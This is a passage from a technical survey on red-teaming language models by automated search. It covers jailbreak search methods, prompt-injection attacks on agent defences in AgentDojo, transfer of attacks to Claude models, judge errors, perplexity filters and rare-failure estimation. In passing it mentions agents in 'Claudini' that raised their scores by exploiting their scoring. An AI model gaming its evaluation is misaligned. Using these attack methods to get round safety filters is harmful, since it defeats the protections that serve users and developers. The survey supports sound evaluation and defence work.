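Shelar and Desell's *ToxSearch* gets a graded loss from a separate scoring service, Google's Perspective API. The search starts with 100 questions on harmful topics. A language model rewrites them, for example by replacing a word, translating the question into Hindi and back, or merging two questions. The target model answers each new question, and the API scores the answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. The search favours rewriting questions whose answers scored high, and continues for 50 rounds.

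The published procedure needs about 1,200 to 1,900 queries per run if each rewriting method produces one question per parent or pair of parents. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers ran on their own machines, so the experiment tests query-only search without a commercial service's limits, filters or updates.

Each of the 12 rewriting methods lowered the toxicity score on average, and only 2 to 8 per cent of the new questions joined the top group, so progress depended on selecting rare improvements. Shelar and Desell conclude that replacing single words works best for the number of queries used. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because only one pair of methods differed significantly in how often their questions joined the top group.

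The search produced 437 distinct top questions. Their mean toxicity score was 0.34, and the highest was 0.60. On six other small open models, the same questions had mean scores between 0.16 and 0.24. Shelar and Desell interpret this as weaker transfer between models, but selection may explain part of the drop. The search scored each question on a single random answer and kept the highest scores, so many of the questions would probably have scored lower on a second try, even with the original model.

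### Starting from a failure

Yu and colleagues' TextHacker guides local search when the tester can see only a classifier's labels. It first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then tries to restore original words while keeping the wrong label. In this second stage, the loss is the number of changed words, which the tester can count without a query. The search uses the label only to check whether a change is allowed.

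TextHacker also uses the model's labels to estimate which word positions matter. If the model still gives the wrong label after the search changes a word, that position probably matters little, and the search becomes more likely to change it again. If the correct label returns, the position probably matters. TextHacker also keeps several altered texts and mixes their words to escape local optima.

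With 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker changed BERT's label for 81.5 per cent of IMDB film reviews and altered 3.4 per cent of the words. A genetic algorithm succeeded on 50.9 per cent and a particle swarm on 60.3 per cent, though both also used the classifier's scores. Those two methods need many queries before they make progress, so the comparison doesn't show that scores are useless. With a limit of 500 queries, the particle swarm did slightly better than TextHacker on all three sentence-pair tasks.

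Yu and colleagues also tested Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier on 20 reviews. TextHacker succeeded on 15 and two earlier label-only methods on 13 each, too small a difference to rank them. These results date from 2022 and concern classifiers, for which random synonyms often produce the first failure. Finding a first failure may be the main difficulty with a chatbot. Once a tester has one, the same idea can reduce a long input to the words that cause the failure, provided the tester runs each version enough times to account for randomness in the answers.

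### Searching on another model

A tester can also search on a surrogate model and then send the resulting inputs to the target. This requires few queries to the target, so it avoids most of the query costs and makes query limits less important. However, inputs that lower the surrogate's loss may not lower the target's loss.

Because Claude models did not return token probabilities, Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4, which did, as the surrogate. They sent the Claude models the tokens found on GPT-4, together with their handwritten prompt, and sampled several answers. The success rates on the 50 requests were as follows.

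| Target | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

These figures combine the effects of the tokens, the prompt and the repeated sampling, so they don't show how much the search contributed. They also show that transfer is unpredictable, even between models from one developer. The zeros are poor evidence of safety, since Claude 3 Opus failed on all 50 requests under a method that needed no search.

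### Automated search against defences and people

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked them with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, and most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the attacks that seemed most promising for each defence, so the study does not show which kind works best overall. They used gradients on only one defence, where GCG, a gradient method, succeeded 96 per cent of the time and reinforcement learning 98 per cent. Despite this result, they call gradient methods for text unreliable and generally recommend the other three.

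The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better inputs. For each case, it ran 32 separate sessions of five attempts each, then adjusted the attacking model based on the scores. For several defences, those scores included the probability of a target text, so the attack needed more than the attacked model's answers.

The evolutionary search ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools for office and travel tasks while an attacker hides instructions in the data it reads. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated new hidden instructions from earlier attempts and their ratings. The search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the median number of queries among the successes.

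| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 75% (58) | 100% (14) |
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) | 99% (14) |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 94% (21) | 75% (45) | 99% (22) |
| PIGuard, a filter | 71% (46) | 49% (82) | 61% (45) |
| MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 89% (20) | 71% (110) | 95% (13) |

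AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a test using only that attack would have missed all of these failures. The researchers gave the search each filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally have. PIGuard still made the agents harder to attack, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without a defence.

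The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect several parallel runs to help more than one longer run. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for searches that succeed quickly from some starting points and never from others.

The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. However, this compares one automated run with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two participants.

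The evidence supports using both human testers and automated search. A large group of people found failures that a single automated run missed, but the automated search did about as well as one dedicated person. Most human attempts also failed, and in the competition's published results for GPT-5, the success rate per submission was at most 2.4 per cent in every challenge.

### How far the results apply to current services

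The newest commercial models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025, and the random-search and Best-of-N results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since released newer models and can change filters and account monitoring at any time, so the percentages do not estimate how often a current service would fail. Plateaus and noisy comparisons are more likely to persist because they come from what the service returns rather than from a particular model.

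Anyone reporting results for a newer model would need to state what access the testers had. A developer's own testers may have token probabilities, a version without filters and permission to send unlimited queries, so their success rate could be far higher than an outsider's on the same model. A low success rate through the public interface may mean that the filters and monitoring work, even though the model itself is still easy to break.

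### Language models that write the test prompts

Nasr and colleagues' search already relies on a language model to propose changes. Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, instead train a small language model to write the prompts directly. For one chosen behaviour, the training tries to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{failure} \mid x) + \log P_0(x) - \log q(x)\big],$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that the trained model writes prompt $x$, and $P_0(x)$ is the same probability before training. The first part rewards prompts that make the target fail. The tester usually can't compute that probability, so a judge's score of the answer takes its place. The second part favours fluent text, and the third rewards variety. A model that always writes the same prompt gets 0 from the third part, while one that chooses equally among 100 prompts gets 4.6.

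Ordinary local search has no such reward, and it tends to return variants of one solution unless the tester restarts it. Lochab and colleagues compared VERA with two evolutionary methods, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, on 50 harmful behaviours. When each method wrote 100 prompts per behaviour, VERA's prompts shared fewer word sequences with one another, and VERA achieved a similar number of successes in much less time. With 1,250 seconds per behaviour, VERA found more successes than either of the others. The target was Vicuna 7B, an old and easily broken open model, so the comparison provides no evidence about current services.

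The variety is limited because the second part of the formula keeps VERA to fluent text, and because two prompts that share few word sequences may still exploit the same weakness.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares model-written prompts with manual testing on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. It reports that the model-written prompts led to 3.9 times as many discoveries for the same number of queries. It does not compare them with local search. The automatic detector was right 89 per cent of the time, so some of the discoveries may be false alarms.

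The best approach depends on whether the tester is more limited in computation or in queries. Swapping a random token takes almost no computation, but a search may need thousands of queries to find a useful swap. A language model takes far more computation to write each proposal, but in Nasr and colleagues' tests the successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries. Training a model as VERA does also takes queries, so it best suits a tester who wants many different failures of the same kind. A search with model-written proposals is likely better for finding a single failure on a service that charges for each query or limits their number.

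## From a low loss to a real failure

A search lowers its loss by any route available, and some inputs lower it without causing a failure that anyone would care about.

### The right beginning and the wrong answer

Suppose a tester wants German answers to English questions and forces the target "Die Antwort ist". The model may write those three words and then continue in English. The token-forcing loss covers only the target tokens, so it can be close to zero whatever comes next.

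In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) saw this happen with the open model Gemma 7B. The target tokens became likely fairly quickly, but the model often refused immediately after producing them, so a tester who watched only the loss would have missed most of its resistance. The model refused in this way only when it had a safety-minded system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Random search succeeded on 46 per cent of harmful requests with Gemma 7B, and on at least 82 per cent with each of nine other models.

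A search can also reach its target through an input that has nothing to do with the tester's question. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, imagine a user who complains publicly that a chatbot wrote "Your face is ugly", without revealing what they typed. The developer wants to find that input. GPT-2 assigned the sentence a probability of almost zero after a direct request for an insult, but 39 per cent after a jumble of English words and Japanese characters.

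The researchers then took 30 real exchanges with chatbots and searched for inputs that made each answer at least as likely as the original input did. A genetic algorithm that started from copies of the answer succeeded 99 per cent of the time. It never recovered the original input, and the search slightly reduced the number of words its inputs shared with the original. Most of these inputs still contained the answer with extra text around it, which probably prompted the model to repeat the answer. A developer can learn from such an input that the model can produce the sentence, but little about whether the complaint is true. Jones and colleagues ruled out this shortcut in their searches for a fixed output by forbidding the prompt and the output to share any token.

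### A better target or a better loss?

If the target is the weak point, changing it should help more than changing how the search measures progress towards it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on Gemma 3 12B. They started from a standard search, with the GCG variant MAC and the token-forcing loss, and made eight changes to it, one at a time. They ran each version 45 times, with three random starts for each of 15 harmful instructions. They then added each finished suffix to 100 instructions not used in the search, and a judge model scored the answers.

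| Change to the standard search | Effect on median success |
|---|---|
| Different or additional loss (four versions) | No consistent gain |
| Different target response (two versions) | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Handwritten starting text | More than twice as high, but very variable |
| Handwritten template around the request | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

One of the two versions with a new target also used a new loss, so only the other version shows the effect of the target alone. The loss may matter more in other settings. When the search worked on ten instructions at once, two of the new losses that had done worse than the standard loss reached about 1.5 times the standard loss's median. These results all come from one model and one search method.

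The template's high score came mostly from its human-written text rather than from search. As a control, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the template without search, putting a row of exclamation marks where the suffix would go. This scored 72 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the same exclamation marks after the plain instruction. Search on single instructions added at most about 6 points to the template's average. In the ten-instruction setting, two versions that combined search with the template scored lower than the template alone.

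### Searching for the prompt and the output together

A tester can avoid choosing a target by searching for the output as well. Jones and colleagues did this in 2023 with ARCA, an algorithm they used to audit GPT-2 and GPT-J, with 762 million and 6 billion parameters. It tries to raise

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $o$ the output, and $\phi$ a score for how well the pair matches the behaviour under test. The second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to produce, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without it, the search could pair a French prompt with any English sentence and claim a perfect score.

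ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. Like AutoPrompt, it shortlists tokens with a fast estimate and then tests them on the model. A run succeeds only if $\phi$ is high enough and the model actually produces $o$.

The estimate has to be adjusted for output tokens. When the search changes the last output token, no later token depends on it, so the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ with respect to its embedding is zero and can't be used to choose a replacement. But a single run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible token at that position. ARCA uses these exact values and relies on the gradient only to estimate the effect on later tokens.

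ARCA had a large advantage over AutoPrompt, whose shortlists rely on the gradient alone, when the output was free to change. In a search for harmless prompts with toxic continuations, ARCA found examples reliably and AutoPrompt found none. The gap was smaller when the output was fixed. ARCA found prompts that GPT-2 completed with the name of a given US senator in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent for AutoPrompt and at most 5 per cent for the relaxation method GBDA. Some of these prompts exposed plain errors, such as GPT-2 completing "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of a senator from Texas.

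Both models are tiny by current standards, so the success rates are of historical interest, but the difficulty with $\phi$ still matters. When Jones and colleagues scored toxicity with a neural network, the search returned pairs that exploited the network's errors and did not show the intended behaviour. They switched to a fixed toxicity score for each token, summed over the text. Strange combinations of words can't distort this sum, but it also misses insults made entirely of harmless words.

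### How judges fail

Most recent studies use a language model as the judge. Boreiko and colleagues checked six judges against human labels for 2,000 answers. Two of the researchers labelled every answer without knowing which attack or model had produced it, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both harmful and relevant to the request.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
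|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, researchers' own instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, instructions from JailbreakBench | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained for HarmBench | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| LlamaGuard 2 8B | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| LlamaGuard 7B | 77% | 8% | 52% |

The first two rows use the same model. Changing its instructions cut the share of missed failures from 42 to 6 per cent but tripled the false alarms. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its prompt and underlying model.

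Even a judge with 92 per cent agreement can be badly misleading when failures are rare. If a share $p$ of the answers is really harmful, the HarmBench judge reports a share of

$$r = 0.82\,p + 0.04\,(1 - p).$$

When $p$ is 2 per cent, the judge flags 5.6 per cent of answers, and about 70 per cent of those are harmless. When $p$ is 80 per cent, it flags only 66 per cent. A tester can correct the reported rate by solving the equation for $p$, but only if the judge makes errors as often on the new answers as on the labelled ones. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), this is doubtful because judges become less reliable when the attack, the model or the type of request changes.

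Search makes these errors worse. Suppose a model gives 100 harmless answers and the judge has an independent 4 per cent chance of flagging each. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.96^{100}$, or 98 per cent, so a search that stops at the first flagged answer will almost certainly stop at a mistake. In practice the errors are not independent, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers. This lowers the risk for repeated sampling that ignores the scores, but a search that compares scores can move towards the answers the judge gets wrong. The agents in *Claudini* that raised their scores without improving their algorithms exploited their scoring in much the same way.

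The judge's errors also follow patterns, which a search can exploit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites evidence that judges give too much weight to style, such as completeness and formatting, and that some models write answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. A search rewarded by such a judge may collect answers that are confident and well formatted but wrong. Scoring the final answers with a judge that the search never used removes some of these cases, but two language models may share the same weakness, so people still have to read a sample.

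### Limits on improbable text

A developer can try to block the gibberish that searches over all tokens usually return. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in a collection of about a trillion tokens. For every stretch of eight tokens, it computes the perplexity

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is how often token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$ in the collection, as a share of all the tokens that do. The filter rejects an input if any stretch exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text passes.

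The formula averages over seven pairs, so a text can pass even if one pair is very unlikely. If six pairs each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the text passes. A text fails if all seven pairs each have a probability of one in 100,000.

The filter stopped nearly all the inputs that GCG and random search had found without it. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the searches to the filter. GCG, for example, considered only swaps that pass it. The table gives average success rates over ten models and 300 requests. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm and PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, so both produce fairly fluent text even without the filter.

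| Search method | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

A developer who tested the filter only on old inputs would therefore have greatly overestimated its protection. Random search did better than GCG partly because it used a handwritten template, which GCG did not have.

Stricter limits work better but block more ordinary text. With a limit that blocks 5 per cent of ordinary text, random search rarely achieved a success rate above 25 per cent on Llama 2 7B. Even the looser limit rejected 29 per cent of the test requests when they were translated into German and 69 per cent in Finnish, compared with 0.3 per cent in English.

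A strict limit also changes which inputs a local search can reach. Suppose each word is one token and the search needs to get from "San Francisco" to "Los Angeles". Swapping one word at a time produces "Los Francisco" or "San Angeles" along the way, and if the filter rejects both, the search is stuck. It needs a move that replaces both words at once, or a penalty for improbable text instead of a ban. Jones and colleagues used a penalty based on the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens, and sometimes fixed the first few words by hand to make the prompts more natural.

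Text that passes a filter may still be something nobody would type, because a sequence of common word pairs can be nonsense. This hardly matters if the tester is concerned about attackers, who can paste anything. A tester who wants to know which failures ordinary users will encounter should start from real messages and allow only changes that users might make, such as typos, rewordings and different details. The search will then miss some failures, but those it finds are more likely to occur in normal use.

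### When the new label is right

A classifier that changes a review's label when "bad" replaces "good" is working properly, because the meaning has changed. The earlier example, where "harmless" replaced "good" in a film review, is harder to decide, because "harmless" is much fainter praise and some readers might agree with the classifier's new label.

Automatic rules can only approximate this judgement. Berger and colleagues criticised strict similarity rules, which made most attacks fail by blocking both swaps that change the meaning and good synonyms. They measured success, the number of queries and the share of words changed, but these measures can't separate the two effects.

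Human readers could judge whether the altered texts still fit their official labels. The tester would give them altered and unaltered texts in random order, without the classifier's labels, and ask them to label each one. Suppose the search changes the classifier's label on 80 per cent of texts, and readers still choose the official label for 70 per cent of those. The success rate is then 56 per cent. The unaltered texts are necessary because readers sometimes disagree with the official label anyway. If readers choose it for only 90 per cent of the unaltered texts, some of their disagreement on the altered texts was not caused by the search.

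### Are the harmful answers any use?

A chatbot may comply with a harmful request and still give a worthless answer. Checking this directly is difficult, because only an expert can tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight types of attack to overcome the refusals, and checked the answers. They define the tax as

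$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_{\text{attack}}$ the accuracy after the attack, counting only questions that the model answers.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR had a tax, or relative loss of accuracy, of up to 91 per cent, which left accuracy at about 8 per cent. Adding an instruction that cancelled the refusal rule had no tax, so the model could still solve the problems. Larger models and easier problems did not reliably reduce the tax.

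Success rates did not predict the tax either. GCG and TAP, another method that has a language model rewrite the request, overcame refusals about equally often on the school problems, but TAP had a much higher tax. An attack that gets answers more often can therefore produce fewer correct ones. If one attack gets an answer 99 per cent of the time with a tax of 91 per cent, and another gets one 40 per cent of the time with no tax, the second produces more than four times as many correct answers.

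The researchers also tested attacks against a commercial model's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them, and compared the results with those for versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless things. PAIR and TAP obtained answers over 99 per cent of the time, and the attacks lowered accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

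It is unclear how well mathematics represents dangerous tasks, which may depend more on recall or on many steps in the real world. The tax is also irrelevant to failures that do harm without being correct, such as an insult or an AI agent deleting a user's files. But when the danger comes from accurate information, a success rate that counts every non-refusal can greatly overstate that danger.

### What to report for each failure

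A test report should let someone else reproduce each failure and decide how much it matters. For a chatbot that answers an English question in German, the entry might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact input | The full text with system prompt and spacing, and the tokens the model received |
| Model version | The dated version, its randomness setting and any active filters |
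| Repeat rate | 60 German answers in 200 new attempts, and none in 200 without the added tokens |
| Judge | The name and version of a language-detection program, its settings, and its error rates on hand-labelled answers |
| Human check | Two people read all 60 flagged answers and 60 others without seeing the judge's verdicts, and confirmed 57 of the 60 |

The repeat rate should exclude the answer that ended the search, since that answer was selected for looking like a success. More attempts also make the estimate more precise. With 60 failures in 200 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 24 to 37 per cent, while with 6 in 20 it is about 15 to 52 per cent. If the input is dangerous, the tester can give the exact text to the developer privately and publish the rest of the entry.

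## What a search that finds nothing shows

A tester who reports that a systematic search found no failures could mean any of four things.

| Meaning of "systematic" | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|
| Repeatable procedure | Someone else can run the same search and compare results |
| Coverage | The search ran the model on every input in a stated set |
| Measured detection rate | The search finds a known share of the failures that exist |
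| Proof of absence | No input in a stated set makes the model fail |

Testers can repeat VNS and searches with restarts if they record the loss, the permitted changes, the shake sizes, the budget and the random seeds. But these searches try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model. A GCG run of 500 steps, with 512 tests per step, tries at most 256,000 inputs out of about $10^{102}$. Testers can still measure the detection rate of such a search by running it on models with known failures.

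VNS and restarts can prove that no failure exists only if they happen to try every input in a finite set, and working through a list does this with far fewer queries. The earlier 20-word review has about 596,000 versions with at most three replacements. Testing them from a list takes one query each, while random sampling would need about 8.3 million draws on average to cover them all. Even trying every input proves that no failure exists only if the judge makes no mistakes and the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

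### Tests with known answers

When a search fails, either the model is hard to break or the search is weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced this problem with Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA. Jones and colleagues' ARCA attack made LLaMA produce toxic words in 61 per cent of cases but Vicuna in only 8 per cent. To find out whether Vicuna's training had made it resistant, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested the attacks on problems that they knew had solutions.

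They built these problems on GPT-2 by brute force. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, placed many short token sequences in front of it, and recorded the model's next token each time. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. They made the rarest next token the target, and an attack passed if it found any sequence that produced that token.

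The targets had a probability of about one in a million over the sequences tried, and the attacks could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Because the pass rates were low, Carlini and colleagues also let the attacks use up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution used.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA passed | GBDA passed |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
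| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

With a detection rate this low, a failed search is very weak evidence that no failure exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a failure exists, and the search would find it 11.1 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a failure exists falls only to 47 per cent. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, it would fall to about 5 per cent.

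Earlier text attacks had low success rates on models like Vicuna, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack would succeed. GCG appeared the same year and usually succeeded on Vicuna. The two experiments used different targets, but the earlier low success rates were probably due more to the attacks than to Vicuna.

These pass rates are mainly of historical interest, since both attacks are old and GPT-2 is tiny. The design is still useful. The random-target task in *Claudini* is similar, because solutions should exist but most searches miss them. A tester can report a detection rate with a confidence interval. For example, a search that finds 12 of 40 known failures has a detection rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 47 per cent.

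The rate applies only to failures that are about as hard to find as those in the test. Brute force can't find the hardest failures, such as one that only a particular 20-token phrase triggers. Researchers can create such failures by training a model to respond to a secret phrase, as in the competition models that Skapars and colleagues tested. However, a trained failure may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

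### No successes in N runs

Suppose each run of a search succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^N$. To get an upper limit for $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. After 100 failed runs, the limit is 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. The approximation is slightly too high for small $N$. With ten runs it gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

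Repeated runs that find nothing put an upper limit on how often that search succeeds with the same budget, loss and way of choosing starting inputs, but there could still be many failure inputs. In the earlier three-word example, the classifier fails on 8 of the 27 allowed texts (about 30 per cent), but single-swap descent from the original text never finds any of them. After 1,000 runs, the tester could correctly say that the search succeeds less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

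Those 1,000 runs count as one because each starts from the same text and stops immediately. Runs that share a stored starting input or a handwritten template may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The limit also depends on how often the judge misses real failures. One of the judges that Boreiko and colleagues checked missed 42 per cent of harmful answers. That judge would confirm only 58 per cent of the real failures a search found, so the limit rises from $3/N$ to about $5.2/N$.

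The limit also doesn't apply to ordinary users, because their messages differ from the inputs a search tries. A tester who wants to know how often users will encounter a failure has to sample real messages. If 10,000 randomly chosen messages produce no failures, the same formula gives a limit of 0.03 per cent per message. Under that limit, a service that receives a million messages a day could still have up to 300 failures a day.

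### Failures that appear after thousands of answers

A model that answers a request safely once may still occasionally give a harmful answer to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, unaltered, to five open models. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly drawn answers with the single answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

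| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers, so false alarms could explain some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, 63 per cent of requests would appear to fail even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

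Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal vectors to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the difference. For $n$ sampled answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely there as in the original. Each then counts as 0.001, and the estimated probability for the original model is 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000.

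The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, and each estimate applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating very rare failures

Importance sampling can also estimate how often random inputs lead to a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, and drew each token independently. They then estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction.

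The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities of its output tokens. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. With this budget, direct sampling nearly always finds no input that produces the target token, and that result can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

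The table lists each method's typical error on the four-layer model. An error factor of 5 means an estimate is typically about five times too high or too low. These factors are converted from the mean squared errors of the logarithms.

| Method | How it works | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | Makes random token swaps guided by gradients, similar to GCG, and reweights the inputs it visits | 5 |
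| ITGIS | Uses gradients to make useful tokens more likely at each position separately, then reweights | 7 |
| QLD | Splits the model's internal vectors into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs | 9 |
| GLD | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score | 12 |
| Constant | Gives the same estimate for every target | 14 |

On the one-layer model, ITGIS did better than MHIS. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent because it treats each position separately. The three-word example is a simple case of the same difficulty.

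MHIS and ITGIS have to find inputs that produce the rare output, so they can fail for the same reasons as any other search. QLD and GLD don't need such inputs. Wu and Hilton explain the potential advantage with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. QLD relies on the assumption that the two parts of the internal vector are independent. This is only roughly true, so QLD's errors persisted even with many more samples.

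In practice the errors would probably be larger. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens, which a tester would not normally know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and inputs without this adjustment. MHIS and ITGIS often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, although each of those outputs had occurred for at least one of the 4.3 billion random inputs. The guided searches therefore missed many failures that were known to exist.

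Parulekar and Liu propose a method that searches among the model's internal vectors instead of its inputs. At each stage, it keeps the vectors that come closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. If each of six stages keeps the closest tenth, the vectors that remain represent a millionth of the original distribution. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from one target to another. QLD tends to overestimate, which may be preferable if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

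These experiments use tiny models and single-token failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates error rates on benchmark questions by learning which kinds of question cause errors and sampling those more often. For models that answer wrongly between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the time, it reports standard errors of about 1 per cent of the estimate. Direct sampling would need around 100 million questions for the same precision at an error rate of 0.01 per cent.

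### Rare failures in commercial models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make commercial models produce extremely long answers. Each prompt has 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the longest answers, changes them slightly and repeats. It resembles local search, but it also tracks what share of all random prompts each stage represents.

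For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final stage, 33.5 per cent of prompts led to at least 20,000 tokens. Each of the three earlier stages had kept a tenth of its prompts, so the estimated probability of reaching that length is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 0.03 per cent. The estimate took 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3 per cent, after 1,900 queries.

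The probabilities depend heavily on how the tester generates the random prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate them, the estimates for some open models changed by a factor of up to about 100. They describe the results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of what users will experience. They checked the method against direct sampling in only four cases, and in all four the behaviour was more common than they estimated it to be for Claude.

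A low estimate of the failure rate offers little reassurance about attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. A failure that occurs on one random input in a billion may be easy to find with gradients, or to copy once someone has published it.

### What a proof costs

The simplest way to prove that no input makes the model fail is to check every one. This works for small sets, such as the single-token replies that Christian and colleagues gave to reward models. For larger sets, a tester can calculate limits on the model's output that hold for all the inputs at once. The interval-bound method replaces each word's vector with a range that covers all its permitted synonyms, then calculates the range of possible values at each layer of the network, up to the final score. If the predicted label's lowest possible margin over any other label is positive, no combination of those synonyms can change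 the prediction. Jia and colleagues applied this method to word substitutions in 2019.

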